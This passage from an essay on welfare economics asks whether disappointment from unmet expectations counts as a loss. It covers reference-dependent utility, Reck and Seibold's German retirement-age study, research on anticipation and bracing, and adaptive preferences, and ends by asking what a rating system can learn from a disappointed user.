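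Ana's expectation raises the same difficulty. We can learn from her choices what she will do once she expects an 8, but not whether getting a 6 after expecting an 8 is worse for her than getting a 6 after expecting a 4, because she never chooses between those two situations. To compare them, we need an assumption about what makes her happy or some direct measure of her happiness.

Kőszegi and Rabin recommend using data on both choices and happiness. They suggest comparing the average happiness of groups in different situations, rather than of people who made different choices in the same situation. They cite Gruber and Mullainathan's (2002) finding that people statistically predicted to be smokers were happier where tobacco taxes were higher. To apply this to disappointment, a researcher could give some customers an accurate description of a service and others an exaggerated one, then measure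 how happy each group was. If the second group was less happy, the exaggeration made them worse off, and Kőszegi and Rabin think that whether their disappointment was a mistake needn't matter for this purpose.

This approach answers a hedonist's question well, but it is less useful to someone who doubts that happiness is the right measure of well-being. Kőszegi and Rabin also leave open how to measure happiness.

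They are more optimistic about using choices to identify mistakes. In their example, a person sees a coin land heads three times in a row. She then prefers a bet paying $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one paying $120 on heads and $90 on tails, although she preferred the second before seeing any flips. If she cares only about her average winnings, she must now think that the chance of tails is above about 54%. She seems to believe that tails is "due". We can then allow for her false belief when we interpret her other choices.

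A researcher might study predictions about disappointment in the same way, by paying people to forecast how they will feel a week after a bad experience. If Ana consistently bet that she would still be upset and then wasn't, we would have reason to give less weight to her avoidance of disappointment, but we would still have to decide how much the disappointment she did feel matters.

### Can economists remove the errors from a preference?

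Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise attempts to work out what people would prefer if they reasoned without error. They use Hausman's term "preference purification" for this approach and cite Kőszegi and Rabin's work on mistakes as one example. They argue that the approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how that inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

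One of their examples involves loss aversion. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), students who already owned a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, so the difference seems irrational. But we can't infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and an economist who calls one of them the true value needs a further argument.

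Infante and colleagues also imagine "SuperReasoner", who has perfect self-control, an enormous memory and every piece of published information, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. The position of the cream cake on a cafeteria counter affects whether Joe chooses it. They ask whether the cake's position would stop affecting SuperReasoner. There is no obvious reason why it should, since none of his powers changes what catches his eye or what he feels like eating.

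We can ask the same question about disappointment. With perfect information, Ana would never have expected an 8 from a service worth 6. But in a fair raffle, even someone who knows the exact odds can lose and be disappointed. That person has made no error an economist could correct, so if the disappointment doesn't count, the explanation must be something other than faulty reasoning.

The criticism is less damaging to Kőszegi and Rabin's coin example. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. The prices provide an objective standard for judging that choice. The odds of a coin toss also provide one, and perhaps so does how long a disappointment lasts. There is no comparable standard for how much a person should mind disappointment. We can therefore say that Ana overestimated how long she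 would be upset without saying that she was wrong to care.

Measuring happiness directly still has a problem, because, as Infante and colleagues point out, people's judgements of their own happiness depend on what they are thinking about at the time. A survey that asks Ana about the service may draw her attention to the shortfall and so give it more importance than it has in the rest of her week.

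Daniel Hausman defends a more modest use of purified preferences. As Infante and colleagues describe his view, preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person, and weaker evidence when something has distorted them. Satisfying her preferences is not what makes her well off, even if they are rational and well informed. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. On his view, Ana's efforts to avoid disappointment would be some evidence that it harms her, but signs that she mispredicts her feelings would weaken that evidence.

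Economists who agree to purify Ana's preferences must still decide which part to remove. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to earlier questions about risky treatments, but those answers are inconsistent. The proposal is to estimate how loss averse the patient is, replace that estimate with a neutral value, and choose accordingly.

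If we do this for Ana by setting λ to 1, her total is 6 + (6 − 8), or 4, and Ben's is still 8. Her disappointment still counts, but no longer double. If we instead decide that the whole comparison with expectations is an error, we set η to 0, and both totals are 6. We can't tell from Ana's choices which correction is right, and some economists now include that decision in their models as an explicit switch.

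## What can welfare economics say while the question is undecided?

In a model that Reck and Seibold published in 2026, a number called π sets whether disappointment counts as a welfare loss. They work out which conclusions about welfare hold under either setting, so economists might agree on a policy even if they disagree about whether disappointment counts.

Their model describes someone who divides her income between one good and everything else. If she buys an amount x of the good and has y left for other things, the utility that explains her choices is:

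- u(x) + y + v(x, r)

Here u(x) + y is her intrinsic utility, and the last term, v(x, r), is the payoff from comparing x with her reference point r. To calculate her welfare, Reck and Seibold multiply that term by π:

- u(x) + y + πv(x, r)

The comparison counts in full if π is 1, while if π is 0 it is treated as a bias and only intrinsic utility counts. The value of π affects how an economist evaluates the result, not what the person does. In the running example, Ana's welfare is 6 − 4π and Ben's is 6 + 2π.

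### Lowering a shopper's reference point

In the simplest version of the model, which Reck and Seibold call simple loss aversion, a shortfall hurts in proportion to its size and a surplus brings no extra pleasure. For example, a shopper with u(x) = 10x − x²/2 might pay 4 for each unit and lose 2 for each unit she falls short of her reference point.

Apart from the comparison, an extra unit is worth 10 − x to her, so she would stop at 6, where it is worth exactly its price. But as long as she is below her reference point, each unit also spares her a loss of 2, which makes it worth buying up to 8. If her reference point is 9, she therefore buys 8 and is still 1 short. If it is 6, she buys 6. Her welfare, leaving out her fixed income, is as follows:

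| Reference point | Amount she buys | Welfare if π = 1 | Welfare if π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 7 | 7 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

Lowering the reference point from 9 to 6 raises her welfare by 4 if π is 1 and by 2 if π is 0.

Between 9 and 8 she buys the same amount, and only the comparison changes. Reck and Seibold call this a *direct effect*. It is worth 2 to her if the comparison counts and nothing if it doesn't.

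As her reference point falls from 8 to 6, she buys two fewer units. Those units cost 8 and were worth only 6 to her apart from the comparison, so she gains 2. If π is 0, this gain is a *behavioural effect*, because the comparison had led her to buy too much and she now buys the right amount. If π is 1, she was right to buy 8 while her reference point was 8, but the lower reference point lets her buy less without feeling a loss. The gain is the same size, but Reck and Seibold count it as a direct effect.

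They also give a general formula for a small rise in the reference point, which applies whenever the person isn't buying exactly her reference amount:

- change in welfare = −(1 − π) × vₓ × xᵣ + π × vᵣ

The first part, the behavioural effect, is the amount that the comparison adds to the appeal of another unit (vₓ) times the change in what she buys (xᵣ). The second part, the direct effect, is the change in the comparison itself (vᵣ). If π is 1, the first part disappears because she is already choosing what is best for her, and a slight change from the best choice makes almost no difference (the envelope theorem). If π is 0, her choices aren't the best for her, so changes in them matter.

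Under simple loss aversion, lowering the reference point never reduces welfare, whichever way π is set. A higher reference point can only increase the consumer's losses or lead her to buy more, and if the comparison is a bias, she is already buying too much. The two effects therefore never offset each other.

The result also covers people who would give disappointment partial weight. Since π doesn't affect what the shopper buys, her welfare changes linearly as π goes from 0 to 1. When π is a half, the move from 9 to 6 is worth 3.

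### Why prices are different

If the shopper's reference point stays at 9 and the government taxes the good at 2 a unit, returning the revenue to her as a fixed sum, she faces a price of 6 and buys 6 units. If π is 0, the tax corrects her mistake and her welfare rises from 16 to 18. If π is 1, her welfare falls from 14 to 12, because the tax leaves her 3 units below her reference point and the pain of that counts against her welfare.

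In Reck and Seibold's *Supplemental Appendix for “The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence”*, the best tax on people below their reference points is an average of their loss weights if π is 0, and zero if π is 1. Without the refund, a higher price would also cost the shopper money on every unit she still bought, and this loss counts whether π is 0 or 1. An economist who hasn't decided on a value for π can therefore recommend a lower reference point to this shopper but can't say whether to tax her.

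### When there is nothing to choose

The shopper gains under both settings because she changes what she buys. Ana only receives a service. If the firm had persuaded her to expect 6 instead of 8, she would still have received a 6, so her behaviour would not have changed and the first part of the formula would be zero. Her gain would be 4π, which is 4 if π is 1 and zero if π is 0. Reck and Seibold study people who make choices, so this is an inference from their equation and not one of their results.

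This makes the result much less useful for ratings. Lowering Ana's expectation would still not harm her in this model, but that is a weak reason to do it. If it takes the firm any effort, that effort is wasted when π is 0 and may be worthwhile when π is 1, so anyone deciding whether to make it has to take a view on π.

The agreement can return when Ana has a choice to make. Suppose she learns just before the service that it will be a 6, but still compares it with the 8 she had expected. The firm offers to upgrade it to an 8 for a price of 5. With η at 1 and λ at 2, and no comparison over money, the upgrade gives her 8 − 5 = 3 and refusing gives her 2, so she pays 5 for an improvement worth 2. If she had expected a 6, refusing would give her 6 and the upgrade 5, even with the pleasure of a surprise, so she would refuse. Her welfare is therefore 3 if she expected an 8 and 6 if she expected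 a 6, whether π is 0 or 1. A system that only collects Ana's ratings can't count on this kind of gain, but one that also sells her upgrades might produce it.

### Retiring at the normal age

Reck and Seibold apply their model to German pensions. The workers they study were all born in 1946, and for most of them Germany's official "normal" retirement age was 65. Workers were roughly thirty times more likely to retire in the month they reached the normal age than the pattern of retirements at nearby ages would predict. Financial incentives don't explain this, because pensions grew by 6% for each year of work after 65, compared with 3.6% for each year before it, which should have encouraged people to keep working.

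Reck and Seibold argue that workers treat the normal retirement age as a reference point for leisure. Someone who retires at 67 feels that she has lost two years of retirement if the normal age is 65, but only one if it is 66. Raising the normal age therefore lowers the reference point for leisure. They estimate that working past the normal age feels as though it costs an extra 46% of gross wages.

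They then simulated two reforms, each of which would delay retirement by an average of four and a half months. One raises the normal age to 66. The other raises the bonus for working past the normal age from 6% to 10.44% a year, which makes leisure more expensive. The effects, in euros per worker, are:

| | Normal age of 66 | Larger bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pension system's finances | +6,358 | −1,741 |
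| Workers, if π = 0 | +1,280 | +9,960 |
| Workers, if π = 1 | +2,391 | +1,217 |
| Total, if π = 0 | +7,638 | +8,219 |
| Total, if π = 1 | +8,749 | −523 |

As the theory predicts, raising the normal age is an improvement under both settings, while the larger bonus is an improvement only if the comparison is a bias. Different assumptions about when people would have retired without a reference point changed the totals by less than €1,000 and did not change their signs. In the 2023 working paper, Reck and Seibold calculated that the best bonus is 20.4% a year if π is 0, but only 7.8% if π is 1.

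But most of the gain from a higher normal age goes to the pension system. If π is 0, workers receive about a sixth of it. In practice, such reforms usually also cut pensions for people who retire before the new age. When Reck and Seibold include such a cut, workers lose €2,379 each if π is 0 and €1,268 if π is 1. The totals don't change, because the pension system gains what the workers lose. So a policy can lower people's reference points and raise total welfare at both values of π, yet leave those people worse off.

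The retirement age is also a different kind of reference point from Ana's forecast, because the government publishes it and describes it as normal. Reck and Seibold acknowledge that something other than loss aversion could produce the same jump in the data. Their study is good evidence that policy can move a reference point, but it can't show whether working past 65 feels like a disappointment.

### When a lower reference point does harm

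The result for simple loss aversion depends on an assumption that choices alone can't confirm. Another shopper might not mind a shortfall but value each unit above her reference point 2 less than she otherwise would, which Reck and Seibold call gain discounting. If the good is worth 12x − x²/2 to her before this discount, she will buy exactly what the original shopper buys at every price and reference point.

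Yet the advice for her is the opposite. Leaving aside the comparison with her reference point, 8 units would be best for her, so lowering that point from 9 to 6 makes her buy too little and reduces her welfare by 2 under both settings of π. Reck and Seibold think loss aversion explains such behaviour better, and they cite psychological and neurological research on how people react to losses. A firm with only sales records would not have that evidence.

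Loss aversion over two goods can also reverse the result. A shopper who expects to buy less also expects to have more money left, so she may feel a loss if she then spends more than she planned. Suppose that the original shopper loses 1 for each unit below her reference point, and that the money for each unit above it also feels like a loss of 1. The payoff from the comparison now peaks at the reference point, and moving away from it hurts in either direction:

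| Reference point | Amount she buys | Welfare if π = 1 | Welfare if π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 15.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 5 | 15.5 | 17.5 |

The best reference point is now 6, the amount she would buy if she made no comparisons. Lowering it from 9 to 6 helps her, and lowering it further harms her. The two settings of π still agree, but the advice is to set the reference point at the right level, which requires knowing what she would want without a reference point.

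German workers may feel both kinds of loss. Someone who retires at 63 has more leisure than is normal but less income, and a higher normal age makes her income look worse by comparison. To estimate how much this matters, Reck and Seibold compared the number of retirements in the two years on either side of 65. They inferred that about 13% of the people who retired exactly at the normal age would otherwise have retired earlier, and the rest later. They warn that this method relies on strong assumptions.

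With losses in both leisure and income, raising the normal age to 66 still produces a total gain, of €7,630 per worker if π is 0 and €2,713 if π is 1. The 2023 working paper and the appendix to the published version give the same totals but different figures for workers, because the working paper's simulation included the pension cut. In the appendix, workers lose €56 each if π is 0 and €4,973 if π is 1. The best normal age now also depends on π. It is above 68 if the comparison is a bias and slightly below 66 if it counts toward welfare.

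A reference point far out of reach can even raise welfare under one setting and lower it under the other. Reck and Seibold's main results assume that each further unit of shortfall hurts as much as the one before. Suppose instead that the original shopper's loss from a shortfall is four times its square root, so that each further unit hurts less. With a reference point of 8, she buys 8 and her welfare is 16 under both settings. With a reference point of 22.5, she is so far from reaching it that she mostly gives up trying and buys 6.5. Her welfare is about 17.9 if π is 0, because she is buying close to the right amount, but only 1.9 if π is 1, because she feels all of the remaining shortfall. Reck and Seibold note that there is little evidence for this pattern when nothing is uncertain, and that it matters only for people far from their reference points.

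### How far could a reference point fall?

Taken literally, simple loss aversion implies that the government should set the normal retirement age as high as it can. Counting pleasant surprises as welfare gains makes the implication more extreme. Under the formula used for Ana and Ben, persuading Ben to expect −100 would raise his total from 8 to 112 if π is 1. No service worth 6 could make him that happy, so the straight-line formula fails here much as it did for large raffle prizes.

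Reck and Seibold have narrowed their claim. In their 2021 abstract, they wrote that lowering reference points "generally improves welfare" and added only that other biases and effects on third parties might outweigh the benefit. A year later, they tied the claim to a simple model of loss aversion, and in the published abstract they report gains only from "local increases" in the retirement age. They also doubt that workers would accept 80 as a normal age to retire.

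A more basic difficulty is that the model takes the reference point as given and lets policy move it independently of everything else. Kőszegi and Rabin rule this out by assuming rational expectations. They made that assumption partly because their formula would otherwise make everyone prefer lower reference points, according to Reck and Seibold. If Ana correctly expects a 6, the firm can't lower her expectation without either deceiving her or giving her something worse. The result therefore applies most naturally to cases like Ana's at the start of the example, when her expectation of an 8 was too high and the firm could have lowered it by telling her the truth.

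The model also leaves out uncertainty, which can cause disappointment even when people know the odds. In a 2025 presentation, Reck and Seibold listed reference dependence under uncertainty among the questions for further work. The model also omits any pleasure people take in looking forward to something, which a lower expectation might spoil.

Even where the result holds, a firm needs to know whose reference point it is changing. The German calculations use 65 as the reference point for every worker, which is plausible because the government publishes a single age, but customers have no such shared number. If a more modest advertisement lowered Ana's expectation from 8 to 7 and left Ben's at 4, only Ana could benefit. If it lowered only Ben's, then under simple loss aversion nobody would benefit. To calculate the total effect, the firm would have to know what each customer expected and how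 much the advertisement changed that expectation, and it can't learn either from their ratings alone.

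## Is a person better off expecting less?

Reck and Seibold's result that a lower reference point can raise welfare resembles old Stoic advice. Epictetus, a Stoic who taught in the early second century, tells readers of his *Handbook* to picture people splashing, pushing and stealing at the public baths before going there themselves. People who have pictured this are less likely to be upset when it happens. He also tells readers to want events to happen as they do happen, instead of wanting events to suit them.

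The advice about the baths is to make an accurate forecast. It would have helped Ana, who would not have been disappointed if she had expected a 6. The advice about wanting goes further, because Ana could forecast a 6 and still long for an 8. Neither requires anyone to expect worse than is likely, but people often draw that conclusion. *Anticipating One's Troubles* (Golub, Gilbert and Wilson, 2009) quotes the novelist Thomas Hardy, who thought that expecting the worst was a "sure game".

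Kenneth Calman, a cancer specialist, applied the idea to medicine in *Quality of Life in Cancer Patients* (1984). He proposed that a patient's quality of life depends on the gap between her present experience and her hopes and expectations. A doctor can therefore help by improving her experience or by encouraging more realistic hopes. When no treatment will restore her strength, encouraging realistic hopes may be all the doctor can do, and a patient who hopes to sit in the garden may be happier than one who still hopes to run.

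But the gap doesn't show how good Ana's experience is. Her service fell 2 short of her expectation. Someone who expected a 2 and received a 2 would have no gap, so by this measure they would have a better quality of life than Ana, even though their service was worth a third as much.

### The pleasure of looking forward

In *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987), George Loewenstein asked students how much they would pay for a kiss from a film star of their choice, immediately or after various delays. They offered the most for a kiss three days away. They would also have paid more to avoid an electric shock in a year's time than an immediate one. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people enjoy waiting for something good and dislike waiting for something bad.

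If Ana spent a pleasant week looking forward to an 8, her total of 2 leaves that week out, but the week should count when we ask whether her high expectation was bad for her.

Gollier and Muermann (2006), in *Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment*, weigh the pleasure of looking forward to a good outcome against the risk of later disappointment. They point out that without the pleasure of anticipation, the lowest expectation would always be best. One of them runs marathons, and can spend three months of training either enjoying the prospect of a fast time or feeling gloomy about a slow one. Optimism makes the training more pleasant but increases the risk of disappointment on race day.

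In their model, a person first commits to an option with an uncertain outcome. She then chooses how optimistic to be, and her beliefs determine both how much she enjoys the wait and what she later compares the outcome with. She can't expect less than the worst possible outcome or more than the best, so the model avoids the absurd result that Ben could cheer himself up by expecting −100.

Suppose that a service is equally likely to be worth 2, 6 or 10, and call the weight on savouring k. Gollier and Muermann use smooth curves, but we can see the trade-off with the straight-line formula, keeping η at 1 and λ at 2. Her total is k times what she expects, plus the average of her intrinsic and gain-loss utility afterwards:

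| She expects | Average utility afterwards | Total if k = 1 | Total if k = 1.5 | Total if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| 6 | 4.67 | 10.67 | 13.67 | 16.67 |
| 10 | −2 | 8 | 13 | 18 |

Raising her expectation by one unit adds k to her pleasure beforehand. Afterwards, it makes her worse off by 1 if the outcome is above her expectation, because she is less pleasantly surprised, and by 2 if the outcome is below it. If she expects between 2 and 6, one outcome in three is below her expectation, so the average loss is 1.33. If she expects between 6 and 10, two in three are below it, so the average loss is 1.67. She is therefore best off expecting the worst if k is below 1.33, the best if k is above 1.67, and a 6 if k is in between.

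Gollier and Muermann prove more generally that stronger anticipatory feelings never lower the best expectation, and that worse odds never raise it. They also suggest that k is larger when the wait is longer, because there is more time to savour the prospect. So a person might be better off being hopeful about next year's holiday and pessimistic about a result she will learn in five minutes.

The model makes the unusual assumption that she can know the true odds and still enjoy believing false ones. She also forms her beliefs after committing to a choice, so they can't lead her to choose badly. In Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005), by contrast, bad choices limit optimism. People enjoy believing that an investment will do well, but too much optimism leads them to take excessive risks. Gollier and Muermann object that this model makes everyone too optimistic, which doesn't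 fit the fact that many households own no shares.

### When the bad news comes early

When we supposed earlier that Ana learned the truth in time to adjust, we gave her a total of 6, but that total didn't include how she felt when she heard the news.

In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2009) add this feeling to their model. In each period, a person gets intrinsic utility from what she consumes and gain-loss utility from any change in what she expects to consume, now or later. News about later consumption has a weight γ between 0 and 1, while a surprise about present consumption has a weight of 1.

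Suppose that the firm emails Ana the day before to tell her that the service will be a 6. With η at 1 and λ at 2, the news costs her 4γ that day. The next day she expects a 6, receives a 6 and feels no disappointment. Her total is 6 − 4γ:

- If γ is 1, her total is 2, exactly what it would have been without the email.
- If γ is 0.5, her total is 4.
- If γ is 0, her total is 6.

The warning makes Ana feel the loss earlier, and it reduces the loss only if news about tomorrow hurts less than a shortfall today. Kőszegi and Rabin note that their earlier models implicitly set γ to 0. They think a value between 0 and 1 is most plausible, with news mattering more as the outcome approaches, but they know of almost no research on how much the timing matters. An early warning therefore probably helps Ana, but we can't say by how much.

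The model also counts the pleasure of her earlier good news. If she had expected a 6 until she read some glowing reviews, the rise to 8 gave her a gain of 2γ. Even if γ is 1, the later loss of 4 outweighs this gain, leaving her 2 worse off than if she had expected a 6 throughout. The pleasure comes only from the change in her expectation, so if she had always expected an 8, she would have felt nothing while she waited. The model therefore leaves out the savouring that Gollier and Muermann describe.

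Vague warnings are another matter. Suppose that tomorrow's service is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and that today Ana hears a rumour that is right with probability q. For a difference of 1 between the two outcomes, Kőszegi and Rabin's average gain-loss utility is:

- −½γη(λ − 1)(q − ½) − q(1 − q)η(λ − 1)

The first part is the effect of the rumour, and the second is the effect of learning the truth. If q is 0.8, a good rumour raises Ana's chance of a 10 from 50% to 80%, which is like gaining 3. A bad rumour is like losing 3, which counts double. On average, the rumour therefore costs her 1.5γ. When she learns the truth, she loses another 1.6 on average, partly because a good rumour that turns out to be false has raised her hopes for nothing. The results for four levels of warning are:

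| Warning | Average if γ = 1 | Average if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Right 60% of the time | −2.9 | −2.65 |
| Right 80% of the time | −3.1 | −2.35 |
| Always right | −2.5 | −1.25 |

A rumour helps only if γ is below 2(q − ½), so a weak enough rumour does harm whenever γ is above 0. Kőszegi and Rabin also prove that combining two pieces of news always makes a person better off if this delays neither. A firm that wants to prepare its customers for a worse service should therefore tell them once and clearly, instead of letting the news come out gradually. Pagel's *Prospective Gain-Loss Utility* proposes a different way of comparing old and new beliefs, but the two methods agree when there are only two possible outcomes, as there are here.

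Kőszegi and Rabin knew of no direct test of whether people dislike receiving news in pieces. They cite indirect evidence from Gneezy and Potters (1997), who let people bet on a lottery with a two-thirds chance of losing their stake. People who bet and learned the result every round staked much less than people who made one decision for three rounds and learned only the combined result. A later experiment by Bellemare and colleagues (2005) suggests that the difference came mostly from how often people learned the results, rather than how often they could change their bets.

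### Does bracing for the worst work?

People seem to lower their expectations when they are about to receive a result. Van Dijk, Zeelenberg and van der Pligt (2003), in *Blessed are those who expect nothing*, varied how soon participants would receive feedback on a test and whether it would be relevant to their view of themselves. Participants lowered their estimates of their scores only when the feedback was both relevant in this way and coming soon. This suggests they were trying to avoid disappointment, but the experiment did not establish that they succeeded. A review that Sweeny and Shepperd co-wrote points out that people may also become less optimistic because they have new information, as when a student remembers a question she got wrong.

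Marshall and Brown (2006) tested whether low expectations make people feel better afterwards. They asked students to practise word puzzles and predict how well they would do on a second set. According to Asia Research News, half of the students then received easier puzzles and half received harder ones. *Why it's best not to expect the worst*, Jarrett's (2006) summary for the British Psychological Society, reports the results for 81 students. Among students who did badly, those who had expected to do well felt better about themselves than those who had expected to do badly. High expectations also went with better feelings among students who did well.

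Both results are the opposite of what Hardy would have predicted, but Marshall and Brown did not choose which students had high expectations. The confident students were also more positive about life in general. In a second study, confident students who succeeded gave more credit to their ability, and those who failed tended not to blame a lack of it. Their outlook could explain both their high expectations and their good mood, so we can't conclude that a gloomy student would feel better if she raised her hopes.

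Golub and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning expectations at random. Harvard undergraduates took a personality test and waited ten minutes for a psychologist to classify them as one of three types. While they waited, a computer program predicted either the best type or the worst, each with a stated probability of 91%. In one experiment, with 36 students, everyone then received the worst classification, and in another, with 39 students, everyone received the best. Students reported their mood five minutes before the result and two minutes after it. These are the averages for the students who saw a prediction, on a scale from −12 to 12:

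| Prediction | Result | Mood before | Mood after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best type | Worst type | 5.97 | 2.34 |
| Worst type | Worst type | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Best type | Best type | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| Worst type | Best type | 0.10 | 4.70 |

Students who expected the worst felt significantly worse while they waited. Once they had their result, their mood did not differ significantly from that of others who got the same result. With only 13 or 14 students in each of these groups, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Golub and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical power was low. The clearest estimate of a benefit is the 0.8 difference in mood after good news, which is much smaller than the 3.7 those students lost beforehand.

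The same researchers also surveyed 138 students waiting for their midterm exam marks, 113 of whom completed a second survey. About three days before the marks came out, students with lower expectations were in a worse mood. A day after students received their marks, their moods depended on the marks but had no measurable connection with what they had expected.

Golub and colleagues cite a statistical problem that Marshall and Brown found in earlier research. Many studies reported that people were unhappier the further their results fell below their expectations. But a bad mark widens that gap and also makes a student unhappy in itself, so the correlation could appear even if expectations made no difference. Researchers have to separate the effect of the mark from that of the expectation, as Golub and colleagues did in the exam study.

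Sweeny and Shepperd (2010), in *The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism*, also accounted for students' actual exam scores, but reached a nearly opposite conclusion. Students who had predicted higher scores felt no better immediately before getting their results and worse afterward.

The timing of the surveys could explain part of the disagreement. Hope may be pleasant for most of a long wait but offer little comfort in the last few minutes, and disappointment may be real but fade within a day. If so, the best approach might be to stay hopeful until shortly before the result and then lower one's expectations, which is roughly what van Dijk and colleagues' participants did. But timing doesn't easily explain why Golub and colleagues found no benefit from low expectations two minutes after the result.

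Feeling bad in advance may not help either. *Ready for the Worst?*, a preprint about 101 first-year students receiving exam grades, links negative feelings beforehand to stronger emotional reactions to the grades, though this may be because anxious students react more strongly to everything. Overall, the evidence suggests that bracing has a small and brief benefit at best, while the harm from a gloomy wait is easier to detect. Golub and colleagues suggest that people overrate bracing because they imagine the moment of getting a bad mark and forget the much longer time they will spend living with it.

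### Opportunities that a pessimist misses

Low expectations can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose the firm had promised Ana and Ben an 8, gave them a 6, and would make up the missing 2 for anyone who complained. Complaining takes effort worth 0.5. Ana complains and ends up with 7.5 in intrinsic utility. Ben never took the promise seriously and is pleased with his 6, so he doesn't complain.

Ben may also stay with the firm when he should leave. If a rival offers a service worth 7, but he assumes that every firm provides about a 4, he has no reason to try it. Or suppose he could apply for a service worth 9, which would be a gain of 3, but he would lose 1 by applying. If his chance of success is 50%, the average gain is 1.5, which is more than he would lose. But if he thinks his chance is only 20%, the average gain seems to be 0.6, so he doesn't apply.

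Mistakes like Ben's can last longer than mistakes like Ana's. Ana expected too much, but she found that out when she used the service. Ben won't learn that the rival's service is worth 7 unless he tries it, and he has no disappointment to prompt him to look.

Expecting too much can also do harm. *Optimistic About Optimism* cites research in which overly optimistic entrepreneurs lost a lot of money on failing businesses, and notes that optimism can make people less inclined to protect themselves against risks. Some people work harder when they expect the worst, according to research by Norem and Cantor (1986), cited by Golub and colleagues. An accurate forecast is usually better for making decisions than one that is too high or too low. Someone who followed Epictetus could forecast accurately, apply for the better service and try not to mind if the application failed.

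### People who have learned to expect little

Ben's low expectation could come from years of bad service. Philosophers call a preference or expectation that has fallen to match poor circumstances an *adaptive preference*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thinks it matters that the fox never chose to stop wanting them. His desire changed without his noticing, to relieve his frustration. People can also reshape their desires deliberately, as Epictetus recommends, and Elster considers only this kind of change compatible with autonomy.

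Elster uses the distinction to criticise utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. He asks whether the Industrial Revolution could have been bad for people if it raised their wants faster than their standard of living. In the running example, suppose people once expected a 4 and got a 4, but later expected an 8 and got a 6. Kőszegi and Rabin's formula implies their total utility fell from 4 to 2. Elster's answer depends on why they were content before. If they had merely resigned themselves to having no alternative, their contentment is a poor reason to prefer the earlier society.

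In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Amartya Sen describes people in lasting hardship, such as landless labourers and women whose husbands dominate them. They learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, perhaps because they could not bear to grieve all the time. He argues that if we measured their well-being by their happiness or by whether they got what they wanted, we would underestimate how badly off they were.

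In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. The widows may have come to think of poor health as normal, or they may have used the words differently. Either way, their answers were a bad guide to their health. Sen concludes that we should assess people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished.

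Martha Nussbaum develops this approach in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less pay than men received for lighter work. The employer promoted men but not women, and Jayamma did not protest because she thought this was simply how things were. Nussbaum responds with a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and the ability to seek work on equal terms. She argues that governments should secure a minimum level of each for everyone, even people who have learned not to ask for it. The aim is to give people opportunities they may decline. Someone with enough food, for example, can still choose to fast.

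Harriet Baber doubts that such cases involve shrunken preferences. In *Adaptive Preference* (2007), she argues that people like Jayamma may want better conditions but be making the best of the options they have. If Jayamma would have lost her job for protesting, her silence doesn't show that she was content with her wages. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), adds that deprived people often deliberately accept bad treatment in one part of their lives to protect something else they value. Outsiders who assume that these people can't think for themselves may take away what those people were trying to protect.

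Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) goes further, arguing that a person can have good reason to act on a preference that has adapted to her circumstances, provided she would endorse it on reflection. A pianist who comes to love teaching after injuring her hand has not deceived herself as the fox did, and she has good reason to teach. Calman's patient may likewise be wise to hope for an afternoon in the garden.

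I think Bruckner is right about what these people have reason to do, but his argument doesn't show that their circumstances are acceptable. The patient's sensible hopes don't make her illness less serious. Jayamma could have been wise to accept her wages even if her employer was wrong to offer them.

The same distinction limits what we can learn from a lack of disappointment. Suppose a third customer has learned to expect a 2. If she receives a 2, the formula gives her a total of 2, the same as Ana's. If she receives a 3, her total is 4, twice Ana's for a service worth half as much. Even someone who thinks Ana's disappointment is a genuine loss should hesitate to conclude from this that the other customer is better off. We could count disappointment when comparing two outcomes for Ana without using these totals to decide who most needs a better service.

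A hedonist could reply that the third customer is doing well if she feels good. But she may be hiding her distress or, as Sen suggests, suppressing it. Low pay or poor health can also cause suffering later, even if she doesn't mind it now. If she shows no disappointment, that could mean the service is good, that she knows of nothing better, or that she is afraid to complain. A firm that spent its money where it received the most complaints would improve Ana's service before hers.

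Disappointment can rise when people's prospects improve. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water but apparently felt no anger about their conditions. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they became much less content and began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Anyone judging the programme by a satisfaction survey at that point would have called it a failure.

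## What can a system learn from a disappointed user's rating?

If Ana reports her total utility as her rating, a preference learner gets a 2. It gets the same rating from the customer who expected service worth 2 and received it, although Ana's service was worth three times as much.

Even if people reported their total utility exactly and all used the scale in the same way, a system could learn little about a service from a rating without information about what the customer expected.

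### One rating, many possible services

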